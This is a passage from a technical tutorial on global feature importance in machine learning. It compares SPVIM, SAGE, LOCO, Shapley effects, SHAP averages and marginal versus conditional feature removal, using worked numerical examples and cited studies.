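Scientists often care less about one trained model than about the population the data came from. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) gives the example of hospital administrators deciding which measurements to collect for predicting patients' outcomes. A score that depends on one model's faults would be a poor guide for that decision.

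SPVIM is the Shapley value of universal predictive power. Performance can mean the share of variance explained, classification accuracy or several other measures. In the running example, the label has a variance of 5 and the best model explains 4 of it, all through $X_1$. If performance is the share of variance explained, the SPVIM scores are 0.8 for $X_1$ and 0 for the other feature. These scores don't depend on which model someone has trained.

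Estimating the scores exactly would take $2^d$ trained models. Williamson and Feng use the fact that Shapley values are also the solution to a weighted regression, which predicts the performance of each feature set from the list of features it contains. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a number of feature sets proportional to the number of examples, using the regression weights as probabilities.
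2. Train a model on each distinct set that came up.
3. Measure each model's performance on data that it was not trained on.
4. Fit the regression, with the constraint that the scores add up to the full model's improvement over using no features.

The weights are highest for very small and very large sets. With 30 features, a particular set of one feature is about 40 million times as likely to be drawn as a particular set of 15. Many draws therefore repeat earlier sets, so the program trains far fewer models than it draws sets. For step 3, it can set aside a validation sample or use cross-fitting, which divides the data into parts and tests each model on the part left out of its training.

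True SPVIM scores can't be negative, although estimates can fall slightly below zero. Williamson and Feng applied the method to data on deaths in hospital and reported that different machine learning algorithms gave similar scores. A measure of the population should give similar scores whichever algorithm is used, but the scores could also be similar because the algorithms share the same weaknesses.

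### Confidence intervals and tests

The standard errors in SAGE's stopping rule also give confidence intervals, but these cover only the randomness of the algorithm. Running it for longer on the 111 patients in the breast cancer test set would shrink the intervals towards zero, but a different 111 patients might still give quite different scores. A narrow interval is therefore not strong evidence about patients in general. Repeating the calculation on resampled test sets would account for the uncertainty from the choice of patients.

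The SPVIM intervals account for the error from training and evaluating models on a limited number of examples and the error from trying only some of the feature sets. Williamson and Feng prove that, in large samples, the variance of a score is the sum of the variances from these two sources. The proof requires the model trained on each feature set to approach the best model for that set, with an error that shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ examples. Reyero Lobo and colleagues report a criticism by Verdinelli and Wasserman that also applies to SPVIM, which is that basing a score on all feature sets is risky because many of them may lead to poor estimates.

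Testing whether a feature has any importance is harder than putting an interval around a large score. If the feature adds nothing, well-trained models with and without it make almost the same predictions. The difference in their losses and the variance of that difference both shrink towards zero, so the usual calculation based on a normal distribution fails. One remedy for LOCO uses separate parts of the data for the two models, so that the difference keeps some variation. Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that this version was much more variable in their experiments, and they warn that it leads to far fewer discoveries.

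A simpler test counts the held-out examples on which the full model has a lower loss than the other model. This sign test gives valid error rates in small samples, but it ignores the size of each improvement. A feature that greatly improves the forecast for a few patients and slightly worsens it for most would fail the test.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no fully valid test for permutation importance. They cite earlier work in which an ordinary t-test produced too many false positives, particularly when features were highly correlated.

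### Credit for features that a correct model doesn't need

Reyero Lobo and colleagues also object to SAGE itself. They argue that a feature should get credit only if it adds something that the other features lack. They express this as a minimal axiom for any importance score $\psi_j$:

$$\psi_j = 0 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad X_j \perp Y \mid X_{D \setminus \{j\}}.$$

The score is zero exactly when feature $j$ adds no information about the label once all the other features are known.

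Their counterexample has two normally distributed features, A and B, with a correlation of 0.6. The label is a multiple of A, so B isn't needed to predict it. They trained boosted trees on 10,000 examples, repeated this 100 times, and found that SAGE gave B a positive score.

If the label equals A and both features have a variance of 1, B alone explains 0.36 of the label's variance through its correlation with A. B gets credit for 0.36 when it is added before A and for nothing when it is added after A, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.18.

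| Measure, for an optimal model | Score of A | Score of B | Satisfies the axiom, according to Reyero Lobo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE with conditional removal | 0.82 | 0.18 | No |
| Each feature alone | 1 | 0.36 | No |
| Surplus SAGE, or LOCO | 0.64 | 0 | Yes |
| SAGE with marginal removal | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 | Yes |

The pattern also held on simulated data with ten correlated features. The methods that satisfy the axiom gave an irrelevant feature a score of about zero, while the others gave it a positive score. The same happened with the year in the bike rental data, but that evidence is weaker because nobody knows whether the year is truly irrelevant to rentals. The researchers acknowledge this and repeated the test with an artificial irrelevant feature, which gave the same result.

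The objection applies to SAGE as Covert and colleagues define it, but not to the version their algorithm usually computes, which uses marginal removal and gives B a score of zero.

Both SAGE variants in the table have weaknesses too. Surplus SAGE, which Reyero Lobo and colleagues take from Ewald and colleagues, is the same as single-feature removal. It counts interactions twice, and in this example it leaves 0.36 of the explained variance unattributed to any feature.

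SAGE with marginal removal gives zero to every feature an optimal model does not use, but it can also give zero to a feature the model needs. Suppose the label is $A - 0.6B$, with the same correlation. With no features known, the average squared error is 0.64. Adding B first raises it to 1, and adding B second lowers it from 0.36 to 0. The two changes cancel, so B scores zero, although a model retrained without B would have an error of 0.23 instead of 0. This contradicts the claim by Reyero Lobo and colleagues that the variant satisfies the axiom in both directions.

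Williamson and Feng make the opposite complaint, which is also made about feature ablation, that highly correlated features get almost no credit. If the correlation between A and B in the first example were 0.99, surplus SAGE would give them 0.02 and 0. A reader might conclude that neither feature matters, although A determines the label completely. SAGE with conditional removal would give 0.51 and 0.49, which shows that either feature alone predicts the label well but hides that only A is necessary. The axiom is therefore sensible for someone who wants to drop every unnecessary feature, but wrong for someone who wants to know which features carry information about the label.

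The axiom also concerns the population rather than a particular model. In the running example, $X_2$ adds nothing to $X_1$, so under the axiom its importance should be zero. Permutation importance gives zero and SAGE gives −1. Reyero Lobo and colleagues would count the −1 as an estimation error, because they define importance for the best possible model and treat a trained model's faults as errors in estimating it. But someone checking whether this model is fit for use needs the −1, because it shows that the model would predict better without $X_2$.

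## Influence on the output across a dataset, and what averaging local scores gives

The SAGE score of −1 doesn't show how far $X_2$ moves the predictions, which is one unit up or down for every input. The dataset-output target measures this movement. It is minus the average loss between the subset prediction and the full model's own output:

$$w(S) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F(X_S), f(X))\big].$$

The target doesn't use labels, so a lender could compute it on last week's applications without waiting to see who repays.

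| Known features | Average squared distance from the model's output | Reduction from knowing them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 4 |
| $X_2$ | 4 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 5 |

In the running example, single-feature removal and the Shapley value both give scores of 4 for $X_1$ and 1 for $X_2$.

### Explained variance and Shapley effects

With squared error and conditional removal, the target has a simple meaning. $F(X_S)$ is the average output over all inputs that share the known values, so the average squared distance from $f(X)$ to $F(X_S)$ is the variance that remains once those values are known. The remaining variance and the explained variance add up to the total, which gives

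$$w(S) = \mathrm{Var}\big(F(X_S)\big) - \mathrm{Var}\big(f(X)\big).$$

The last term is the same for every $S$, so it cancels out of the scores. The target is therefore, up to a constant, the variance of the output that the features in $S$ explain.

This quantity comes from sensitivity analysis, which studies how uncertainty in a model's inputs contributes to uncertainty in its output. The model is often an engineering simulation. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) credits Owen with proposing in 2014 to use the Shapley value to divide the explained variance among the inputs. The resulting scores are called Shapley effects.

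Sensitivity analysts already had the Sobol' indices. A feature's first-order index is the share of the variance in the model's output that the feature explains alone, and its total index is the share left unexplained when only that feature is unknown. If the features are independent and don't interact, the two indices are equal for each feature, and each type of index sums to 1 across the features. Otherwise the sums can be more or less than 1.

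Suppose a model outputs $A + B$, where both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.6. The output variance is 3.2.

| | Score of $A$ | Score of $B$ | Sum, as a share of the output variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance each feature explains alone | 2.56 | 2.56 | 160% |
| Variance lost when each feature alone is unknown | 0.64 | 0.64 | 40% |
| Shapley effect | 1.60 | 1.60 | 100% |

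Interactions have the opposite effect. In the model $x_1x_2 + x_3$ from the previous section, $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact, so the first-order indices add up to 50% and the total indices to 150%.

Fumagalli and colleagues found a real example of this in a boosted-tree model of Californian house prices. Median income alone explained almost none of the output variance, so a first-order index would have made it look irrelevant. But it had a strong effect once its interactions were counted, particularly those with latitude and longitude.

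With conditional removal, learning another feature never reduces the explained variance, so Shapley effects can't be negative. Dividing them by the output variance turns them into percentages, which are 80% and 20% in the running example. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) describes them as convenient to interpret for this reason, but notes that they have limitations. As with SAGE, one limitation is that a feature the model never uses can get credit through its correlation with one it does use.

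One could also define the target as the variance that remains when only the features outside $S$ are known. This gives the same Shapley values because it amounts to adding the features in reverse order, and the Shapley value averages over all orders. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) also reports that an alternative definition leads to the same effects.

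*Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) uses an extension of Shapley effects that also covers groups of inputs. Shapley effects don't use labels, which makes them suitable for some questions about fairness. If past loan decisions were biased, a model that copies the bias could predict the recorded decisions well, and the applicant's sex would appear helpful under a loss-based score. A Shapley effect measures how much of the variation in the model's decisions is linked to sex, whether or not that variation matches the records.

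### Comparing output scores with loss scores

Covert and colleagues point out in their supplementary materials that this kind of sensitivity analysis is SAGE with the model's output in place of the label. When the model is optimal, the swap makes no difference to the scores. To see why, let $m(X_S)$ be the true average label given the features in $S$. With squared error and conditional removal, the predictive power of $S$ is

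$$v(S) - v(\varnothing) = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(F(X_S), m(X_S)\big) - \mathrm{Var}\big(F(X_S)\big).$$

For an optimal model, $F(X_S)$ equals $m(X_S)$, so the covariance is a variance and the right-hand side is $\mathrm{Var}(F(X_S))$, the variance that $S$ explains. The Shapley effects and the SAGE scores are then identical.

For other models, the difference between them shows how the model misuses a feature. Suppose the features are independent, each with variance 1, and both the model and the true average label are weighted sums of the features.

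| Model's use of the feature | True weight | Model's weight | Shapley effect | SAGE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Uses a useless feature | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Overreacts to a useful feature | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Underreacts to a useful feature | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ignores a useful feature | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley effect is higher than the SAGE score when the model relies on a feature too much. For a useless feature in a model like this, the SAGE score is the negative of the Shapley effect, as it is for $X_2$ in the running example. A useful feature with double the right weight has a large Shapley effect but a SAGE score of zero, because the excess weight adds as much error as the feature's information removes. Someone who saw only the SAGE score might drop the feature, but halving its weight would be better.

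A model that leaves out one useful feature and uses all the others correctly has identical Shapley effects and SAGE scores, so equal scores don't prove that the model is optimal. This contradicts Covert and colleagues, who write that the two are equal only when the loss is squared error and the model outputs the true average label. Comparing the scores can reveal features that the model uses incorrectly, but not useful features that it doesn't use.

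The notation can also cause confusion, because $Y$ usually means the model's output in sensitivity analysis but the label in machine learning. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, define Shapley effects as shares of $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, where $Y$ is the observed response. In the running example, using explained variance in the label would give scores of 4 and 0 instead of 4 and 1, and the scores would not show the model's mistake.

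### Which averages give which global scores

A global score can also be an average of local ones. Because the Shapley value is additive, averaging the targets over the dataset and then computing a score gives the same result as computing a score for each example and then averaging. For the output-loss target,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi_i(w_X)\big] = \phi_i\big(\mathbb{E}[w_X]\big) = \phi_i(w).$$

Covert and colleagues' framework also gives the averages for the other targets. The prediction-loss target averages to the dataset-loss target, so LossSHAP scores average to SAGE scores. Expected-loss scores, which are already averaged over the labels, also average to SAGE scores. Output-loss scores average to Shapley effects when the loss is squared error.

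The running example confirms this for $X_2$. When $x_1 = 1$, there are four equally likely combinations of input and label.

| Input | Label | LossSHAP score | Output-loss score | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| $(1, -1)$ | 3 | −5 | −1 | −1 |
| $(1, -1)$ | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The combinations with $x_1 = -1$ give the same averages by symmetry. The LossSHAP scores average to the SAGE score of −1, and the output-loss scores average to the Shapley effect of 1.

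The local and global calculations must use the same removal rule and compute the loss in the same way. TreeExplainer averages the losses over the reference records instead of averaging the predictions first. So its average scores here would be 8 and 0, which are the model's permutation scores, not its SAGE scores.

With conditional removal, each feature's ordinary SHAP scores average to zero over all inputs. The average of $F(X_S)$ is the model's average prediction whichever features $S$ contains, so adding a feature doesn't change that average, and the feature's positive and negative scores cancel.

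### The mean absolute SHAP value

To stop the positive and negative scores from cancelling, users usually average their absolute values:

$$I_i = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\phi_i(u_X)\big|.$$

The common bar charts of SHAP feature importance show this quantity. In the textbook chapter *SHAP*, body mass has the longest bar for a model that classifies penguins, changing the predicted probability by 25 percentage points on average.

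In the running example, the mean absolute values of the local scores are 2 for $X_1$ and 1 for $X_2$. The SAGE scores are 4 and −1, and the Shapley effects are 4 and 1. Taking the absolute value breaks the additivity that links local scores to global ones, so the mean absolute values generally match neither the SAGE scores nor the Shapley effects.

The mean absolute value can't match SAGE because it doesn't use the labels. It differs from Shapley effects partly in its units. For a model that predicts prices in euros, the mean absolute value is in euros, while a Shapley effect is in squared euros. The two measures can also rank features differently. Suppose the features are independent and the model adds up their contributions. One feature contributes $+1$ or $-1$ to every prediction. Another contributes $+10$ for 2% of inputs, $-10$ for another 2%, and nothing for the rest. The first feature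 has the larger mean absolute value (1 versus 0.4) but the smaller Shapley effect (1 versus 4).

| | Mean absolute SHAP value | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|
| Small effect on every prediction | 1 | 1 |
| Large effect on a few predictions | 0.4 | 4 |

The mean absolute value ranks the first feature higher, but the Shapley effect ranks the second higher. The second feature would probably matter to a patient with a rare drug allergy.

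Squaring the SHAP values before averaging solves the problem of units, but matches the Shapley effects only under certain conditions. Fumagalli and colleagues split a model's output into a constant, a part for each feature alone, and a part for each interaction. If the features are independent, the variances of these parts add up to the output variance. The Shapley value divides each part equally among the features involved. Let $\sigma_T^2$ be the variance of the part that belongs to the set of features $T$. It follows that

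$$\text{Shapley effect} = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\sigma_T^2}{|T|}, \qquad \text{mean squared SHAP value} = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\sigma_T^2}{|T|^2}.$$

The denominators differ because SHAP divides the interaction's value by $|T|$ before it is squared, while a Shapley effect divides the interaction's variance by $|T|$. With independent features, a feature's mean squared SHAP value therefore equals its Shapley effect only if the feature takes part in no interactions. The running example has no interactions, and the mean squares are 4 and 1. For the model $x_1x_2 + x_3$, the Shapley effects are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, but the mean squares are 0.25, 0.25 and 1, so the mean squares omit half of the interaction's variance.

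Correlation between features also makes the mean squares of SHAP values differ from Shapley effects. When the model outputs $A$ alone and the correlation between $A$ and $B$ is 0.6, the mean squares of the conditional SHAP values are 0.73 for $A$ and 0.09 for $B$, while the Shapley effects are 0.82 and 0.18.

A different average of the same SHAP values does give the Shapley effects, even with interactions and correlated features. With conditional removal,

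$$\phi_i(w) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_i(u_X), f(X)\big)$$

under squared error. For any one input, $f(x)$ is a fixed number, so $f(x)\,\phi_i(u_x)$ is the Shapley value of the target $f(x)F(x_S)$. Averaged over all inputs, this target is $\mathbb{E}[F(X_S)^2]$, which is the explained variance plus a constant. In the example with $B$, its SHAP value is $0.3B$, and the covariance of $0.3B$ with $A$ is 0.18, as it should be. Someone who has already computed conditional SHAP values can therefore get the Shapley effects with one extra multiplication per example.

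Replacing $f(X)$ with the label in this covariance measures whether a feature's contributions move in the same direction as the labels. In the running example, the result is 4 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$.

### Noise features with large SHAP values

$X_2$ has half the mean absolute SHAP value of $X_1$, but its permutation importance on new data is zero. The two measures can differ in this way whenever a model has learned from noise in its training data.

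*From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) demonstrates this with a random forest trained on Titanic passenger records. The features included the passenger's ID, which has no useful connection with survival. An ID has so many values that decision trees can use it to pick out individual passengers and memorise their outcomes. Permutation importance did not rate the ID as important, but the SHAP scores gave it a non-zero importance.

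The paper attributes the non-zero score to evaluating each tree in the random forest on both the passengers in its random training sample and those left out of it. But using only the passengers left out wouldn't by itself bring a mean absolute SHAP value down to zero, because the trees' predictions still depend on passenger ID, even for passengers they weren't trained on.

The paper's remedy also uses the outcomes, multiplying each SHAP value by the passenger's label before averaging. This is essentially the covariance with the label described above. It eliminated the ID's spurious contribution for the passengers left out. The ID still moved their predictions, but not consistently towards the right answer.

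*Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* gives further evidence, from a simulation, that features with many values are the main problem. In one version, only the feature $X_2$ affected the probability of the label. Across 100 fits of a 400-tree forest, SHAP inflated the importance of the other four features, which had more distinct values. An older score based on the trees' splits had the same bias to a greater degree.

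These scores are misleading if the aim is to find features related to the label. Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021) warn that overestimating the importance of irrelevant features can lead to false discoveries. However, a non-zero score for the passenger ID correctly describes the model, because the forest uses it. The textbook chapter *Permutation Feature Importance* recommends SHAP importance for finding which features a model used.

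SHAP importance and permutation importance are therefore most useful together. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), a study of cooperation in groups, reports both for its predictive models. The permutation scores come from shuffling each feature 30 times in the validation data and measure how much the feature matters to predictive performance. The SHAP values show the size and direction of each feature's effect on the predictions. A feature with a high SHAP score and almost no permutation importance would be a good candidate for removal, although correlated features can produce the same pattern.

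Loss-based SHAP values can also detect noise features, as long as they keep their signs. *LLpowershap* (2024), a feature selection method, computes them on test data because noise features scored lower there than on the training data. It doesn't take absolute values, which the paper describes as inappropriate for these scores. In the running example, absolute values would raise the average LossSHAP score of $X_2$ from −1 to 2.5, and the predictions that $X_2$ harmed most would contribute the most to its apparent importance.

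### Averages over part of the dataset

A global average can hide differences between groups. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are children, and its model uses one blood test, $X_1$, for children and another, $X_2$, for adults. Each test result is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, independently of the other and of age, and the model outputs the result of the test it uses for that patient. If the labels follow the same rule exactly, LOCO gives each test a score of 0.5 across all patients. Among children, $X_1$ scores 1 and $X_2$ scores 0, and the scores are reversed among adults.

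Ordinary SHAP scores don't separate the groups completely either. For a child with two positive results, $X_1$ gets 0.75, $X_2$ gets 0.25 and age gets 0. $X_2$, the adults' test, gets credit because it affects the average prediction whenever age is still unknown. Amoukou and Brunel regard this as a basic flaw in local Shapley values, and prove that it can occur in any model made of separate linear pieces, even if the features are independent. Whether it is a flaw depends on the question, as with the similar objection behind VARSHAP. The 0.25 is reasonable for comparing this child with all patients, but would mislead a parent who asks which test the model used.

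Their alternative, R-LOCO, computes global scores within regions of similar inputs:

1. Train the full model and the reduced models that LOCO needs.
2. For each example, record how much better the full model predicts the label than each of the other models does.
3. Group examples for which these differences are similar.
4. Average the differences within each group. These averages are the group's feature scores.
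5. Give a new input the scores of the group whose examples are closest to it.

Because the scores are averages of the same differences, the average of the groups' scores, weighted by group size, gives the ordinary LOCO scores for the whole dataset. In the hospital example, the method could separate the children from the adults and give the irrelevant test a score of zero in both groups.

Noisy labels make the grouping harder. In the running example, even with the best possible models, leaving out $X_1$ raises the squared error at every input by 8 for half of the labels and by 0 for the other half. Grouping by these differences would therefore sort the examples by their noise, and a new input would be equally close to both groups. It could get a score of 8 or 0 for $X_1$, although the average at that input is 4.

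Averaging each input's differences over its possible labels before grouping would remove this noise, but most datasets record only one label per input.

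## How the way of removing features changes what is measured

Marginal and conditional removal give the same scores in the running example because its features are independent. When features are correlated, the two methods can give different scores for the same model and target.

An extreme case is a feature and its exact copy. As before, $X_1$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance and the label is $Y = 2X_1 + e$. But now $X_2$ always equals $X_1$, and the model is the optimal one, $f(x) = 2x_1$. The model never uses $x_2$. At the input $(1, 1)$, the subset predictions are:

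| Known features | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1$ | 2 | 2 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The rules differ only when $x_2$ is known and $x_1$ is missing. Marginal removal draws $x_1$ independently of $x_2$, so the outputs 2 and −2 average to 0. Conditional removal draws $x_1$ given $x_2 = 1$, which implies $x_1 = 1$, so the output is 2.

When the target is the prediction, marginal removal gives $X_1$ a Shapley value of 2 and $X_2$ a value of 0. With conditional removal, whichever feature is added first raises the prediction by 2 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature a value of 1. When the target is the loss across the dataset, the average squared error falls from 5 when the model predicts 0 to 1 when it predicts $2x_1$. Marginal removal attributes the whole reduction of 4 to $X_1$ and none to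 $X_2$, while conditional removal attributes 2 to each.

Both calculations use the same model, data and loss, but the model's loss when only $X_2$ is available is 5 under one rule and 1 under the other. This loss is therefore undefined until we choose how to remove $X_1$.

### What each rule assumes

| Removal rule | Assumption | Prediction scores at $(1, 1)$ | Dataset-loss scores |
|---|---|---|---|
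| Default value of 0 | Missing features equal 0 | 2 and 0 | 4 and 0 |
| Default value of 1 | Missing features equal 1 | 0 and 0 | 8 and 0 |
| Marginal removal | Missing values don't depend on known ones | 2 and 0 | 4 and 0 |
| Conditional removal | The distribution of the missing values given the known ones is available | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Surrogate model | The surrogate has learned the average output for every feature set | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
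| Retraining | Each new model is the best possible for its features | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |

Replacing removed features with default values takes the least computation, because the model runs only once for each feature set. A default of 0 gives the same results as marginal removal here because each feature averages 0 and the model is linear. With a default of 1, $X_1$ scores zero at $(1, 1)$ because its value is already 1. Its dataset-loss score doubles to 8, because the model without $X_1$ always predicts 2, which gives an average loss of 9.

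Marginal removal can be justified as an approximation to conditional removal, which assumes that the features are independent. It can also be justified as a separate rule that doesn't need this assumption, but it still runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, such as $x_1 = -1$ with $x_2 = 1$.

To train a surrogate, the program hides a random set of features, marks them as missing, and adjusts the surrogate to match $f(x)$. In the copy example, the full model outputs 2 whenever the surrogate receives $x_2 = 1$, so the surrogate learns to output 2. Covert and colleagues prove that the best possible surrogate gives the conditional average under squared error or cross entropy, as long as the choice of hidden features doesn't depend on the input. They randomly choose the number of visible features and then the features themselves, so that training also includes very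 small and very large sets.

Retraining fits a new model to the labels for each feature set. It gives the same results as conditional removal when all the models are optimal, but the two can differ when the full model is flawed. In the running example, where $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$, a surrogate that receives only $x_2$ would reproduce the full model's mistake and output $x_2$, while a retrained model would correct the mistake and output 0.

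When a tree splits on a missing feature, one version of SHAP for decision trees follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way. This roughly approximates conditional removal, but Covert and colleagues find that the resulting predictions don't correspond to any single distribution of the data.

### Whether an unused feature can earn credit

Conditional removal gives $X_2$ half the credit for a prediction that doesn't use it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider this a mistake. In almost the same example, where the model outputs $x_1$ and the features are 0 or 1, they show that the copy gets a score of 0.25 when both features are 1. So a non-zero score doesn't prove that a model depends on a feature.

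This is consistent with the property that the Shapley value gives zero to a feature that never changes the target. Under conditional removal, learning $x_2$ changes the target from 0 to 2 when $x_1$ is unknown, even though changing $x_2$ never changes the model's output.

One argument for marginal removal rests on viewing the model as a device whose inputs cause its output. A person's true features are distinct from the numbers entered into the model, so an analyst can change the age entered, for example, without changing the person's age. Marginal removal calculates the average output when the analyst fixes some inputs and lets the others vary as they usually do. The argument doesn't require knowing what causes what outside the computer.

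The original SHAP paper defined the method with conditional removal and used marginal removal as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal removal is the right choice, and that attempts to bring it closer to the conditional definition make it worse.

Their experiments add little to this argument. They compared the two rules on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor data, and took $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the correct score for a feature with weight $\alpha_j$. Marginal removal gives this formula for any linear model, so its scores had to match the correct ones, apart from sampling error.

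Covert and colleagues defend conditional removal by arguing that subset predictions should obey the rules of probability. In the copy example, marginal removal gives a prediction of 0 when only $x_2 = 1$ is known, but the model outputs 2 for every input with $x_2 = 1$. The predictions from marginal removal would make sense only if the features were independent. Covert and colleagues prove that the conditional average is the only rule that extends the full model to smaller feature sets and is consistent with the data distribution.

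Conditional removal also has some support from psychology. In research by Kahneman and Tversky, people who imagined how a bad event could have gone differently tended to replace a surprising detail with a more likely one. Conditional removal similarly gives more weight to likely alternatives. This resemblance may make its scores feel natural, but it is weak evidence about which features a model uses.

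Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, names Aas and colleagues and Frye and colleagues as other advocates of conditional removal, which respects the dependence between features. Frye and colleagues also proposed the surrogate approach for computing it. A common objection to marginal removal is that it tests the model on inputs unlike any real data. Three models that give identical outputs whenever $x_1 = x_2$ show how much those inputs can matter:

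| Model | Marginal scores at $(1, 1)$ | Conditional scores at $(1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| $12x_1 - 10x_2$ | 12 and −10 | 1 and 1 |

These models give the same output on every real input, but the third model's large marginal scores are a useful warning of a risk that the conditional scores don't show. If a fault reversed the sign of $x_2$, the third model's output would jump from 2 to 22, while the first model's would stay the same.

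Suppose a lender's model uses a person's neighbourhood but not their ethnicity, and the neighbourhood reveals the ethnicity exactly. Marginal removal gives ethnicity a score of zero, which correctly shows that editing that field would have no effect. An auditor who saw only that zero might miss that the model's decisions differ by ethnic group. Conditional removal would give ethnicity half the credit, but the scores would be the same if the model used ethnicity and ignored the neighbourhood, so the auditor couldn't tell from them which of the two the model uses.

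The two sides are closer than their theoretical claims suggest. Covert and colleagues recommend conditional removal for finding hidden influences, such as bias linked to a sensitive attribute, and for studying relationships in the data. They concede that other rules may be better for learning how the model calculates its predictions. Gnasso likewise thinks the rules measure different quantities and doesn't consider either better in general.

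Copies of a feature can also dilute its score. If the data contained ten copies of $X_1$ and the model used only one, conditional removal would give each copy a score of 0.2. A reader could easily overlook all ten, although together they determine the prediction. Marginal removal would give 2 to the copy the model uses, but if training had spread the weight evenly across the copies, it would also give each one 0.2.

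The minimal axiom of Reyero Lobo and colleagues gives zero to any feature that adds nothing to the others, so every copy of a duplicated feature would score zero. They avoid this by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and they suggest removing duplicates beforehand or keeping one representative of each group. This works for exact copies, but not for near-copies such as the earlier pair with a correlation of 0.99.

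*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach, which uses knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world. If $X_2$ causes $X_1$, then setting $x_2$ to 1 also sets $x_1$ to 1, and the scores in the copy example are 1 and 1. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$ instead, setting $x_2$ doesn't change $x_1$, and the scores are 2 and 0. The method can also separate a feature's direct effect from its effect through other features. It can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, but only if that feature influences one the model does use. However, the analyst needs to know the causal structure, which the data alone often can't reveal.

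### Reading the targets as information

Conditional removal also lets us interpret each target in terms of information or explained variance. Covert and colleagues derive the following interpretations, some of which hold only up to a constant that doesn't affect the scores.

| Target | Reading for log loss | Reading for squared loss | Needs an optimal model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Probability of the chosen class given $x_S$ | Average label given $x_S$ | Yes |
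| Prediction-loss | Pointwise mutual information between the recorded label and $x_S$ | Minus the squared distance from the average label given $x_S$ to the recorded label | Yes |
| Expected-loss | Minus the KL divergence between the label's distribution given $x$ and given $x_S$ | Minus the squared distance between the average label given $x$ and given $x_S$ | Yes |
| Output-loss | Minus the KL divergence between the model's output given $x$ and given $x_S$ | Minus the squared distance between the model's output and its average given $x_S$ | No |
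| Dataset-loss | Mutual information between the label and $X_S$ | Variance of the label that $X_S$ explains | Yes |
| Dataset-output | Mutual information between the model's output and $X_S$ | Variance of the output that $X_S$ explains | No |

Mutual information is the average of pointwise mutual information over the dataset. It measures how much knowing $X_S$ reduces uncertainty about the label. For the model's output, it measures the reduction in uncertainty about a hypothetical label drawn from the model's predicted probabilities.

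Two entries don't need an optimal model because they describe only the model, and conditional removal gives the correct average of its output whether or not that output is accurate. The other four describe the real label, so $F(x_S)$ has to be the true probability or average of that label. The flawed model in the running example doesn't meet this condition, and its dataset-loss score for $X_2$ is −1, even though no feature can explain a negative amount of the label's variance. Its dataset-output score for $X_2$ is 1, which is still the amount of the output's variance that $X_2$ explains.

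Marginal removal can make these interpretations wrong even if the model is optimal. The medical test in the earlier example raises the probability of disease from 10% to 50%. Suppose the hospital records the result in two columns but the model uses only one. For an ill patient, each column has a pointwise mutual information of 1.61 with the diagnosis. Under conditional removal, the target is 1.61 higher when either column is known, and the Shapley value gives each about 0.80. Under marginal removal, the target doesn't change when only the unused column is known, even though that column carries the same information about the disease as the other.

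The squared-loss interpretations in the table hold for distributions of any shape. Restating them in terms of mutual information or KL divergence requires normal distributions and sometimes further adjustments, so Covert and colleagues advise stating them as distances and variances.

### Thirty explanations of the same income predictions

To see how much the removal rule matters in practice, Covert and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on census data to predict from 12 features whether a person earns more than $50,000. They combined six removal rules with five summaries to get 30 methods, all of them explaining the model's prediction. They compared the methods' explanations for 256 people.

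The six rules were default values (the mean for continuous features and the most common value for discrete ones), marginal removal, a surrogate, a separate model for every feature set, and two simpler variants of marginal removal. One variant draws each missing feature independently of the other missing features. The other draws each missing feature uniformly from its range, so a rare value is as likely as a common one.

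Default values and uniform draws produced explanations very different from those of the other rules. Marginal removal gave almost the same results whether or not it kept the dependence among the missing features. Covert and colleagues suggest that the dependence is weak in these data or that the model doesn't capture it. The surrogate's explanations were the closest to those from separate models.

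They also used the separate models as a stand-in for exact conditional removal, which they couldn't compute. The surrogate matched the separate models best on average, by both correlation and squared error, although it occasionally made large errors. The two versions of marginal removal sometimes did about as well but were usually worse. A surrogate is therefore a reasonable substitute for training thousands of models. But we can't conclude from this comparison that conditional removal is the better rule, because the separate models were chosen to approximate it.

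The choice of summary mattered too. Shapley values were close to Banzhaf values, which average a feature's changes with equal weight on every feature set. The summary that differed most from the others averages the prediction over all sets containing the feature, without subtracting the prediction for sets that lack it. In a similar test on breast cancer data, with the dataset-loss target, Shapley rankings under different removal rules agreed more with each other than with the rankings other summaries gave under the same rule.

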